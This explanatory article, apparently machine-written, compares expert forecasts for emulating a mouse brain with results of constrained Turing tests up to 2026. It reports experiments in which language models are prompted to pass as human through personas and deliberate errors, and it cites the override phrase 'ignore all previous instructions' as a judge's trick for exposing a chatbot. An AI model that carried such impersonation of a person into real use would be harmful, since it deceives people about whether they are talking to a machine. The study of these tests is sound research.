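# When experts expect a working mouse brain emulation and a chatbot that passes a Turing test

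## The two milestones and how experts' dates are stated

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that copies the causal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. A Turing test is a text conversation in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. Scientists and forecasters have long tried to predict when someone will first emulate a mouse brain and when a chatbot will first pass a Turing test with set limits on time and format.

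People compare the two because both would do some of what a brain does, but by very different methods. An emulation has to copy a brain, while a chatbot can use any method that produces convincing conversation. When the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he wanted to allow any engineering technique, and even machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked.

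Turing thought that making a computer play the imitation game well was mainly a programming problem, and he expected the engineering to keep up. He guessed that the computer would need to store about 10⁹ binary digits, while estimates for the brain ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵. At his own pace of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers could write that much in fifty years "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a quicker method, so he suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it. He did not know whether to start with chess or with sense organs and English, and he thought people should try both.

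In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) wrote that emulation appeared to have a well-defined goal that engineers might reach by extending the technology of the day, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far artificial intelligence was from success. They did not claim that emulation would come first. Still, a reader in 2008 could fairly have concluded that emulation was easier to put a date on, though the conversational machine has since arrived and emulation has not.

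Neither route requires anyone to understand the mind first. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to know little about what went on inside it. Sandberg and Bostrom argued that an emulation needs a complete low-level description of a brain and the local rules for how its parts change from moment to moment. On their hypothesis, a theory of why the cortex is organised as it is would be welcome but not necessary.

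### Emulation, simulation and connectome

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that reproduces the low-level functions of another program or machine. Sandberg and Bostrom contrast it with a simulation, which mimics only the outward results. They also give a formal version. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, I its inputs and O its outputs, so that

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

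The computer model has its own state X and its own rules:

X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)) and O(t) = G(X(t)).

The model simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, its rule for changing state, F, is the same as the brain's rule, f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states, so that the outputs match because the internal dynamics do.

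Taken strictly, this standard is too demanding for any brain model. Even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until two runs no longer resemble each other. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already in the brain. An emulated mouse in a maze would then need to behave only as the original might have, without matching its every turn.

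Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to continue a text plausibly. A model trained on one person's diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent a plausible one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would contain the memory trace, if there was one.

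A chatbot passing a Turing test is therefore very weak evidence of how close emulation is. Max Schons, who led that report, made a similar point in a May 2026 article from the Allen Institute, a nonprofit research centre in Seattle. He said that language models are in a sense brain simulators, since they replicate certain aspects of human behaviour, but that their architecture differs from the human brain's.

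In everyday use, "brain simulation" can also mean any computer model of brain activity, whether or not it reproduces the behaviour of a real brain. Researchers have used large clusters of processors to run simulations approaching the human brain in scale, but these use much simplified neurons and do not behave like a person. "Whole brain" has no standard definition either. Zanichelli and colleagues reserve it for models that include at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain.

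A connectome is a map of the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image these, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The map does not show how often the neurons fire or in what patterns, so an emulation needs much more than a connectome.

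The relevant brains differ enormously in size. Zanichelli and colleagues give the count for the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long, and the Allen Institute gives the other three.

| Animal | Neurons (approximate) | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | about 470 times as many |
| Mouse | 70 million | 500 times as many |
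| Human | 86 billion | about 1,200 times as many |

Small animals have proved harder to emulate than one would expect from their neuron counts. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, the field is only now beginning to gather the data needed for meaningful progress towards emulating the worm.

### The Turing test

In Turing's original "imitation game", an interrogator sits in a separate room and exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman. The interrogator tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

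The usual modern form of the test has three parties and drops the guessing about sex. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes a judge conversing by text with two witnesses at once, one human and one machine, each trying to persuade the judge that it is the human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human. A judge choosing at random would pick the machine 50% of the time on average. In the simpler two-party version, the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is a person.

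The difficulty of a Turing test depends on its conditions. A constrained Turing test has conditions that help the machine, such as a five-minute limit, text-only conversation and untrained judges. An adversarial Turing test is long, and its judges know the subject and try hard to expose the machine. Two forecasters who give dates for "passing the Turing test" may therefore have quite different events in mind.

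### How a forecaster states a date

A careful forecaster gives several years, each with a probability. For example, a hypothetical neuroscientist, Ruth, might say there is a 10% chance that the first mouse emulation will exist by 2042, a 50% chance by 2060 and a 90% chance by 2110. These are her 10%, 50% and 90% years.

The probabilities are cumulative. Ruth's 50% year is 2060, so she thinks the emulation is as likely to arrive by the end of that year as to arrive later or never. This makes 2060 her median, though she may give only about a 2% chance to the emulation arriving in 2060 itself.

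Her 80% interval runs from her 10% year, 2042, to her 90% year, 2110. She gives a 10% chance that the emulation comes before 2042 and a 10% chance that it comes after 2110 or never. A 50% interval requires two more figures, her 25% and 75% years. If those are 2050 and 2080, she gives even odds that the emulation comes between them. Over many questions, about four in five of a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals will contain the true answer, so a single miss is weak evidence of poor calibration.

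Ruth's interval is lopsided, with 18 years before the median and 50 after it. This is often true of forecasts for distant technologies, because the dates can't be earlier than the present but can be arbitrarily late. If she believed there was a 15% chance that nobody would ever emulate a mouse, she couldn't give a 90% year, because her probability would never rise above 85%.

A group's median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. Suppose Ruth and four colleagues give 50% years of 2040, 2055, 2060, 2095 and "never". Their median is 2060. These answers have no average, because "never" is not a number. Even if everyone gave a year, a single answer of 3000 would push the average centuries into the future.

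Published group results often list the median 10%, 50% and 90% years together. These figures describe how unsure the typical respondent is, but not how much respondents disagree with each other. Ruth's four colleagues, for example, have 50% years ranging from 2040 to never, and a reader couldn't tell that from the medians alone.

### Where the forecasts come from

In a survey of specialists, people who work in the field answer the same questions. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of neuroscientists conducted in 2024. Respondents know the science, but they typically answer once, on their own, with nothing at stake if they are wrong. Knowing how synapses work also doesn't make someone good at predicting when an engineering project will be finished.

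A forecasting tournament asks participants, over a set period, for probabilities on a fixed list of questions. The participants may be specialists, practised forecasters or both. Organisers usually let them revise their answers, often have them argue with each other, and reward accuracy. A forecasting platform is a website that pools predictions from volunteers who need not be experts. Metaculus combines its users' probabilities, while on Manifold users trade with play money and the market price serves as the probability. Forecasts on platforms can change within hours of news, and the questions normally come with written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. Both tournaments and platforms are weaker on distant questions, because forecasters who may wait forty years to learn their scores have little reason to work hard on their answers.

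Some dates come from a single expert. Turing wrote that in about fifty years computers would play his game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. He specified the test precisely but gave no probability for the date. Many expert statements are vaguer. The Allen Institute's article describes human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away", which fits 2050 about as well as 2080. Converting such a phrase into a year adds information that the expert did not supply.

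### What "consensus" could mean

A claim that experts agree about a date can mean at least three things. The weakest is that they agree on the order of events. For example, nearly all of them might expect a worm emulation before a mouse emulation and a mouse emulation before a human one, but their dates for each might differ by a century.

Agreement on a median year is only sometimes as strong as it sounds. If the medians from a survey, a tournament and a platform all fall near 2060, that deserves some attention, although the three groups may have read the same articles. Within one group, a median is no evidence of agreement, because any set of dated answers has one. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found an example of this on a different question, how likely it is that a well-preserved brain retains enough information for someone to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer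 was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so rather few respondents held a view close to the median.

The most demanding sense of consensus is agreement on a narrow range, where most forecasters give similar medians and each is fairly sure. People who plan around a date need this kind of consensus, and a headline that quotes a single year tends to imply it. If Ruth's colleagues all adopted her date of 2060 but each kept an interval nearly seventy years wide, they still wouldn't have it.

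Language models have already passed five-minute and fifteen-minute Turing tests in Jones and Bergen's experiments at the University of California San Diego. The median neuroscientist in the 2024 survey expects a mouse emulation around 2065.

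## What counts as passing a constrained Turing test

Whether those language models passed depends on the rules, and Turing didn't specify how long the game should last, how many times to play it or exactly how to score it. People who have since run tests, offered prizes or placed bets have filled these gaps in different ways.

### Turing's versions of the game

In the 1950 game, the interrogator knows the hidden man and woman only as X and Y, and must say at the end which is which. The woman's job is to help the interrogator. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She would gain nothing by adding "I am the woman, don't listen to him!", since the man could type the same. The interrogator can't hear the players' voices or demand practical demonstrations.

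A machine that takes the man's part may lie. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about 30 seconds, receives the wrong answer, 105,621 instead of 105,721. Turing explained later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes deliberately, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine.

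The game between the man and the woman also sets a benchmark, since the machine has to fool interrogators as often as the man does. If interrogators misidentify the man and woman in 40 of 100 games, a machine does well enough if they get at least 40 of its 100 games wrong. If the men fooled interrogators only 20 times, the machine would need only 20. The philosopher Jack Copeland, introducing a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, argues that the man-imitates-woman game is therefore part of how the test is scored. He doubts that the machine has to pass as a woman, because Turing later gives the other player's part to a man.

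Testers rarely measure this benchmark. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) measured it at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand for *A Rigorous Turing Test*. Their interrogators identified the man and the woman in only 16 of 37 games, so they were wrong 57% of the time. By Turing's standard, a machine would therefore have had to fool its interrogators more often than not. The language model the researchers tested, GPT-4-Turbo, fooled one of 37. With so few games the benchmark is imprecise, and Temtsin and colleagues could not distinguish their interrogators' accuracy from guessing. They still recommend measuring the benchmark, although this requires a second experiment alongside the first.

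Turing changed the rules two years later in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a BBC radio discussion with the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and Braithwaite. A jury replaces the lone interrogator. The jurors question one hidden player at a time and judge "quite a number of times", and sometimes the player is a man. To pass, the machine has to fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury, though Turing didn't specify what proportion would count.

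Turing saw a weakness in the jury format, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a reference work from MIT Press. Jurors who feared the embarrassment of being fooled might answer "machine" every time without proper thought. An interrogator facing one human and one machine can't do this, because one of the two must be the human.

### Why the 70% remark is not a pass mark

Turing predicted that in about fifty years, interrogators would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. This forecast is the source of the common belief that a machine passes his test if it fools 30% of judges in that time.

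Turing offered this prediction as one of his "own beliefs", several pages after he had set out the game and its benchmark. The same sentence includes a figure for the computer's storage capacity, and nobody thinks that having more or less memory disqualifies a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the test from the prediction. It treats the interrogator's accuracy, the time allowed and the number of exchanges as adjustable parameters, which Turing happened to fix when he made it.

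In the 1952 broadcast, Turing said that a machine would need at least 100 years to pass. He may have become more pessimistic since 1950, but the two forecasts are easier to reconcile if the 1950 one described a stage on the way to passing.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that several accounts instead use the numbers in Turing's forecast to score the test. In 2014, people claimed on this basis that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed after it fooled 33% of the judges in a competition. Temtsin and colleagues call that a misinterpretation. A judge who is right 70% of the time is still right more than twice as often as wrong. To apply the 1950 benchmark to Goostman, the organisers would have needed to know how often a man pretending to be a woman fooled similar judges.

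### What testers can constrain

A shorter game generally helps the machine because the judge can ask fewer questions, and in a three-party test has to divide them between two witnesses. A chatbot can also use up the time with long answers. When Temtsin and colleagues set no limit, their interrogators took a median of 12 minutes to decide in games with the computer and 24 minutes in games with a man and a woman. A five-minute limit would have cut most of these conversations short.

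It's less clear how much the extra minutes improve judges' accuracy. Temtsin and colleagues found no significant relationship between the length of a game and whether the interrogator was right, but their interrogators made only one mistake in the games with a computer, too few to show an effect of length in those games. The machines had a narrower margin in Jones and Bergen's fifteen-minute games than in the five-minute ones, but the leading models were different, so this comparison doesn't settle the question either.

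Expert judges make the test harder to pass. In a public online test, Jones and Bergen (2023, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*) found that people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at detecting the machine. This is a correlation, and people who are good at the game may play it more. Still, knowing how chatbots usually respond probably helps.

Turing, however, didn't want expert judges. His forecast concerned an "average interrogator", and in 1952 he said that the interrogator should not be an expert on machines. Temtsin and colleagues therefore excluded people with a background in computer science or philosophy from their imitation games with a computer. Untrained judges make the test easier for the machine, but a panel of AI researchers would depart from Turing's design.

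Commentators also disagree about what the judges may ask. According to Copeland, their questions can be as penetrating and wide-ranging as they like. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science holds that Turing's test disallows the trick questions computer scientists have used to expose chatbots, such as asking who "he" is in a sentence that mentions two men. Such a ban would help a machine that converses fluently but has gaps in its understanding.

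The test's difficulty also depends on the human witness. A machine has a harder task when the witness writes clearly and tries to help the judge than when the witness types three words at a time. Turing wanted his human player to help the judge, but in *Human or Not?*, a two-minute online game that about 1.5 million people played, participants could imitate a chatbot to mislead their partner. Such imitation makes it harder to tell a machine from a person.

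In a three-party test, the judge can put the same question to both witnesses and compare their answers. Temtsin and colleagues consider this format harder for a machine. In a two-party test, the judge can only rely on a memory of how people usually write, and the result depends heavily on how suspicious the judge is. A judge who always answers "machine" will catch every chatbot but also reject every human.

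If the conversation is limited to text, the machine doesn't need a convincing voice, face or body. Turing wanted this because he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. The gold medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, required a robot, and nobody won it. Limiting the subject also helps the machine. In a version Turing described in 1948, the judge played chess against both a person and a program, and Turing thought it might be quite hard to tell which was which.

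Giving a machine a persona, or invented character, can lower the judge's expectations. Goostman's developers modelled it on a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made judges more forgiving of its limited conversation. Jones and Bergen told some of their models to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In their earlier two-party work, they told GPT-4 to be bad at maths and not know much. Temtsin and colleagues compare this with the Goostman strategy.

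This objection has some force, since an ignorant teenager is easier to imitate than a well-read adult. But some role-playing is unavoidable, because a chatbot that truthfully answers "Are you a bot?" loses at once. Temtsin and colleagues themselves told GPT-4-Turbo to be a student at their university, pick a name and make frequent grammatical errors. Testers can still reasonably vary how much the character excuses poor answers.

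### One result under different pass marks

In a three-party game, a win rate of 50% means that judges find the machine and the person equally convincing.

A 50% score does not have the same meaning in a two-party test. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, reported that judges called GPT-4 human in 54% of five-minute conversations, which meets a 50% threshold. But the judges called the real people human 67% of the time, so GPT-4 fell 13 percentage points short of the human rate.

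Even in three-party games, testers can choose among several pass marks. In one set of Jones and Bergen's games, judges picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model playing without a persona, as the human in 32 of 76 games (42.1%). The model passes if the rule requires 30% but fails if it requires 50%.

A more lenient rule lets a machine pass if its win rate is "not significantly below 50%". GPT-4.5's 32 wins fell short of the ordinary 50% mark, but the p-value was 0.09. If judges were only guessing, a result this low or lower would occur about 9% of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant only when p is below 0.05, so GPT-4.5 passes under this rule.

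The lenient rule is too easy to pass in a small experiment. A machine that won 3 games out of 10 would pass, because a guessing judge produces a result that low about 17% of the time. If GPT-4.5 had won 42.1% of 400 games instead of 76, p would have been about 0.001 and it would have failed. Failing to show that a machine is worse than a person doesn't show that it is as good. With 76 games, a 95% confidence interval for GPT-4.5's underlying win rate runs from about 32% to 53%, so judges may have found it nearly as convincing as a person or much less so.

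### Four sets of rules

Jones and Bergen's five-minute three-party test is among the easier ones for a machine, except for its pass mark, which was a 50% win rate. Their judges were undergraduates and people recruited from an online panel.

The Loebner Prize offered a silver medal and $25,000 to a program that fooled half the judges in a three-party test. Temtsin and colleagues report that the organisers varied the length of the test from 5 to 25 minutes over the years, and that no program met the standard. Each year's bronze medal went to the best program entered, which did not have to pass the test.

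*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out much more detailed rules for a bet between inventor Ray Kurzweil and software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029. A committee with one member for each side and a neutral third appoints three judges and three human "foils", whom the judges must not know personally or by reputation. Each judge interviews the computer and all three foils by text for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours. The judges need not be experts. The computer and the foils may all invent their life histories, so a persona is allowed.

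The computer then has to pass two tests. At least two of the three judges must call it human. The judges also rank the four candidates from 1, the least human, to 4, the most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two foils. The rules bar biological neurons from the computer but permit non-biological emulations of them, so a human whole-brain emulation could in principle win the bet for Kurzweil.

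Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) concerns an adversarial test, and all three adjectives in the title make it harder for the machine to pass. The title does not specify the test's length in minutes or a pass mark, so anyone quoting a date from the question should check its resolution criteria. The Kurzweil-Kapor bet has a separate Metaculus question, Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), and forecasts for the two questions are not interchangeable.

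| Rule set | Length | Judges | Witnesses | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute three-party test | 5 minutes, shared between two conversations | Online recruits and undergraduates | One human, one machine | 50% win rate |
| Loebner silver medal | 5 to 25 minutes, depending on the year | Contest judges | One human, one machine | Fool 50% of judges |
| Kurzweil-Kapor bet | 2 hours with each witness | Three people whom a committee appoints | Three humans, one computer | Fool two of three judges, and match or beat the median rank of two humans |
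| Metaculus question, going by its title | "Long" | "Informed", in an "adversarial" test | Not in the title | Not in the title |

### How much a panel of three can tell

The bet's requirement to fool two judges out of three may look like a pass mark of about 67%, but a machine can meet it with a much lower success rate. Let p be the chance that any one judge calls the computer human, and suppose that the judges decide independently. The computer can fool exactly two of them in three ways, because any of the three may be the one who isn't fooled. Each way has probability p²(1−p). The chance of fooling all three is p³. So the chance of fooling at least two is

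3p²(1−p) + p³.

At p = 0.6 this comes to 0.432 + 0.216 = 0.648, or about 65%. At p = 0.4 it is 0.288 + 0.064 = 0.352, or about 35%. A computer with a 40% chance of fooling each judge would therefore fool a majority of the panel about one time in three, and one with a 60% chance would fail to do so about as often. The better computer is only about 1.8 times as likely to succeed, so a single panel's result is weak evidence of which kind of computer was tested. Real judges would not be fully independent, since all three would interview the same computer and foils. If they always agreed, the panel's chance of being fooled would be p.

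The value of p also depends on the number of witnesses. Suppose the judges know that exactly one of the four candidates is a computer but can't tell them apart. Each judge would guess correctly only a quarter of the time, so p would be 0.75, and the computer would fool at least two judges 84% of the time. In a three-party game with one human witness and one computer, a judge who also couldn't tell them apart would pick the computer as the human only half the time. A win rate from Jones and Bergen's games therefore can't be used directly as p to calculate a computer's chance in the bet.

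The ranking requirement is stricter. Even a perfect imitator could fail it by chance if two of the three judges ranked it last. This would happen about 16% of the time if the judges ranked the candidates at random. The computer could also fail with a middling rank if two of the foils did better.

The result also depends on how the committee handles repeated trials. Each session has at least three trials, but the general rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. Ignoring the ranking, if the computer with p = 0.4 faces three independent panels, it has a 73% chance of fooling a majority of judges on at least one panel, but only about a 4% chance of doing so on all three.

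## How machines have done in Turing tests up to 2026

Machines did badly for most of the test's history. No program won the Loebner Prize's silver medal, and the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled only a third of its judges in its supposed pass in 2014. When Jones and Bergen later tested ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, judges picked it over a real person in 23% of games. The judges and rules were different, but chatbots don't seem to have improved much in the half century between ELIZA and Eugene Goostman.

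Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) report in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* that players of the two-minute game "Human or Not?" identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a language-model bot. The bots therefore passed as human in about 40% of their chats. Short messages and strict turn-taking helped the bots, as did the backstories, slang and deliberate flaws their designers gave them. Some bots also left in the middle of a game, as a bored person might.

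Jones and Bergen then ran two-party tests with conversations of about five minutes. In the first, which was open to the public online, the best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, according to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of particular people. In their later controlled experiment, GPT-4 scored 54%, real people 67% and ELIZA 22%. GPT-4o, a newer model, scored 77% in a replication.

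Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 and other LLMs in the Turing Test*, offers two ways to read such figures. What he calls an absolute criterion requires judges to mistake the machine for a person at least as often as they correctly recognise a person, and GPT-4 fails it. A relative criterion measures how close the machine came, and GPT-4 came fairly close. Giunti was answering a 2025 paper by Restrepo Echavarría, who had concluded that ChatGPT-4 fails the test after interrogators correctly identified the machine in nine of ten three-party games, each lasting seven minutes. Giunti thinks such limited data and rigid criteria don't fully justify that verdict.

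### The San Diego experiments

The strongest evidence for a pass comes from the three-party experiments that Jones and Bergen published after peer review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at their own university and 158 people through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each person played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the human witness. The judge's screen showed the chats with the human and the machine side by side. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies so it wouldn't answer impossibly fast.

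Jones and Bergen told every language model in a written prompt that it was in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human. The prompt also included the game's rules and recent news. They told some models to play the slang-using introvert described earlier. They chose this persona after a pilot study with five prompts and seven models, and publicly registered their hypotheses before running the main experiments.

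They analysed 1,023 games. The table gives each machine's win rate.

| Machine | Prolific recruits | Undergraduates | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 76% | 69% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 65% | 45% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 47% | 26% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 27% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 25% | 17% | 21% |

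With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the human witnesses in both groups by a statistically significant margin. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, also with the persona, beat them among the Prolific recruits, but among the undergraduates it won slightly less than half its games and passed only because the shortfall wasn't statistically significant. Without the persona, both models won significantly less than half their games among the undergraduates.

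ELIZA served as a check on the judges. If they had clicked at random, every machine would have scored about 50%, and a pass would have meant nothing. ELIZA scored 23%, which shows that judges could tell some machines from people. That is still surprisingly high for a program of its age, and a sceptic might suspect that many judges weren't paying attention.

A little algebra shows how far that suspicion goes. Suppose a share g of verdicts are coin flips, and attentive judges pick the machine with probability w. The machine's win rate is then

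g/2 + (1 − g)w.

If attentive judges never fall for ELIZA, its 23% win rate implies that g, the share of verdicts that were guesses, is 46%. Guessing pulls a win rate towards 50%, so GPT-4.5 would have had to win over about 93% of the attentive judges to reach 73%. Careless judging could therefore help a mediocre machine pass, but it can't explain how GPT-4.5 beat real people. The true share of guesses was probably lower than 46%, since some judges chose ELIZA because they found it sarcastic or rude and didn't think an AI would be.

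Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games, so a judge who always reversed her first impression would have identified the machine 73% of the time. In a strict sense, then, it was distinguishable from a person. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so if two real people competed as witnesses, one of them might win most of the games too.

### Tripling the time

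The median game in the first experiments had eight messages. To check whether more time would change the result, Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with 205 Prolific recruits. Every game lasted exactly 15 minutes, and the median game had 22 messages. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so the experiment used GPT-5 with the same persona.

GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa-3.1-405B won 84 of 151 (56%), and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%). Both language models passed, though GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was marginally significant.

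GPT-5 wasn't in the five-minute games, but LLaMa-3.1-405B and ELIZA were, and both did worse among Prolific recruits in the 15-minute games. LLaMa-3.1-405B dropped from 65% to 56% and ELIZA from 27% to 17%. Neither drop is significant on its own (p is roughly 0.1 for each), but both are in the same direction. Within the five-minute experiments, judges also did better against LLaMa-3.1-405B in games that ran longer. In the 15-minute games, however, the number of messages made no difference to judges' accuracy.

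*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) offers a similar hint. People tried to pick the real one of two written group discussions and were right 61% of the time, and longer discussions seemed easier to identify. Extra time probably helps a judge a little. If another tripling, to 45 minutes, lowered LLaMa-3.1-405B's win rate by nine more points, to about 47%, the model would still pass under the lenient rule in an experiment of the same size.

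### One mistake in 37 games

Untimed games at the University of Canterbury had nearly the opposite result, with GPT-4-Turbo fooling the interrogator in only one of 37. Temtsin and colleagues conclude from this, in the August 2026 version of their paper, that claims of a pass are premature. Allowing for the small sample, they estimate that their interrogators' underlying accuracy was between 88% and 100%.

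The difference in models may explain some of the gap in results, since GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and Restrepo Echavarría's interrogators also caught a GPT-4 model nearly every time. But LLaMa-3.1-405B, which dates from 2024, passed with a persona, and GPT-4o, from the same family as GPT-4-Turbo, won about a fifth of its San Diego games without one. Unless GPT-4-Turbo was far less convincing than GPT-4o, something besides the model must have differed between the two universities.

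There is better evidence that the persona matters, because Jones and Bergen assigned it at random while keeping the model the same, and it doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to play a student who answered in formal language, in no more than two sentences, and seldom asked questions back. Judges in San Diego cited linguistic style most often when they explained their verdicts, so the formal language could well have revealed that GPT-4-Turbo was a machine. The instruction to make frequent grammatical errors may not have helped either, because formal prose full of mistakes is an odd way for a student to chat.

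Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain the positive results in other studies, but this fits poorly with the game lengths. Their median game with the computer lasted 12 minutes, less than the 15-minute games in which GPT-5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B passed. Four of their games ended within five minutes, and the interrogators were right in all four. The comparison is imperfect, though, because their interrogators could continue until they felt sure, and about one in ten of their games ran past 23 minutes.

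The Canterbury judges may also have paid closer attention than the San Diego judges. They came to a laboratory, rehearsed the whole procedure with a dummy chatbot and played a single game, while the San Diego judges played several rounds in a row online. More careful judging might explain why GPT-4-Turbo did so much worse in Canterbury than ELIZA did in San Diego, but not why the San Diego judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than real people.

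One experiment could separate the three main explanations. Researchers would test GPT-4-Turbo and a newer model, each with the formal student prompt and with the introverted persona, in both five-minute games and games with no time limit. They would randomly assign judges from a single pool to the eight combinations. About 190 games would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point effect of any one factor, such as a rise in win rate from 40% to 60%. Detecting an equally large interaction, such as the persona helping the newer model 20 points more than the older one, would take about four times as many games.

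### A newer model, tested in Finnish

A test from May 2026 changes two of the three factors at once. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, tested ChatGPT 5.2, a newer model than any tested in San Diego or Canterbury, in three-party games with no time limit. The games were in Finnish, and the researchers expected the model to fail. Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from written Finnish. Earlier research had found that even second-generation Finnish Somalis had trouble passing as majority Finns.

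In 36 games, judges identified the human correctly 17 times and wrongly 16 times, and were undecided three times. The model passed under the rule that Segersven and Henttonen had registered in advance. A newer model with a casual persona can evidently pass without a time limit. This counts against Temtsin and colleagues' suggestion that their result might extend to other language models.

The Finnish test was somewhat less demanding than "no time limit" suggests. Games took 30 to 100 minutes, but the median judge asked only five questions, so there were fewer exchanges than in the 15-minute games in San Diego. Everyone was judge and witness at the same time, and could spend much of an hour answering someone else's questions. The software also told the model to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one clue. The pass is again a failure to find a difference, and with undecided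 games left out, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be from 35% to 67%.

### Does the persona do the work?

One objection to the San Diego result is that the credit belongs to clever instructions rather than to the models. Jones and Bergen answer that every program needs instructions, including ELIZA. Developers could also train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. Jones and Bergen concede, however, that the models couldn't work out on their own how to seem human, even when told that they were in a Turing test. Bergen makes the same point in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, a UC San Diego press release about the experiments.

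That concession already looks dated. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to suggest a prompt, rather than writing a persona themselves. It suggested a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types fast on a phone, writes incomplete sentences, forgets details and avoids lists and constant friendly validation. The researchers used this prompt unchanged except for the rule about length.

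A fairer complaint is that nobody coached the human witnesses. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. The result depends on both the model and its prompt, but this matters little for deciding when the milestone is reached, since even the demanding Kurzweil-Kapor rules let the computer invent a life history.

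### Would better judges catch it?

The San Diego judges had no training, and many used poor methods. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because models are trained on so many descriptions of both. Judges did best when they typed something strange or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, a common trick for making a chatbot abandon its role. Few tried either approach, and those who did may have been better judges to begin with.

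In 23 rounds, the Finnish judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. They were right in two of those rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in the other six. When people pretend to belong to a group, their language usually gives them away, so the judges were relying on a rule that works against human impostors.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tested whether judges miss available clues. More than 3,800 people read pairs of short written answers to questions about a story, one by a person and one by a model, and tried to identify which was which. They did better than chance against both GPT-4 and GPT-5, but GPT-5 was harder to spot. A simple statistical classifier, using features such as typos and punctuation, still separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with about 92% accuracy. GPT-5 was also better than the human judges at telling the answers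 apart. The study used single answers rather than conversations, and the models were not trying to fool a judge, so a model with a persona that makes typos on purpose would presumably be harder to classify. Even so, the result suggests that people overlook a good deal of usable evidence.

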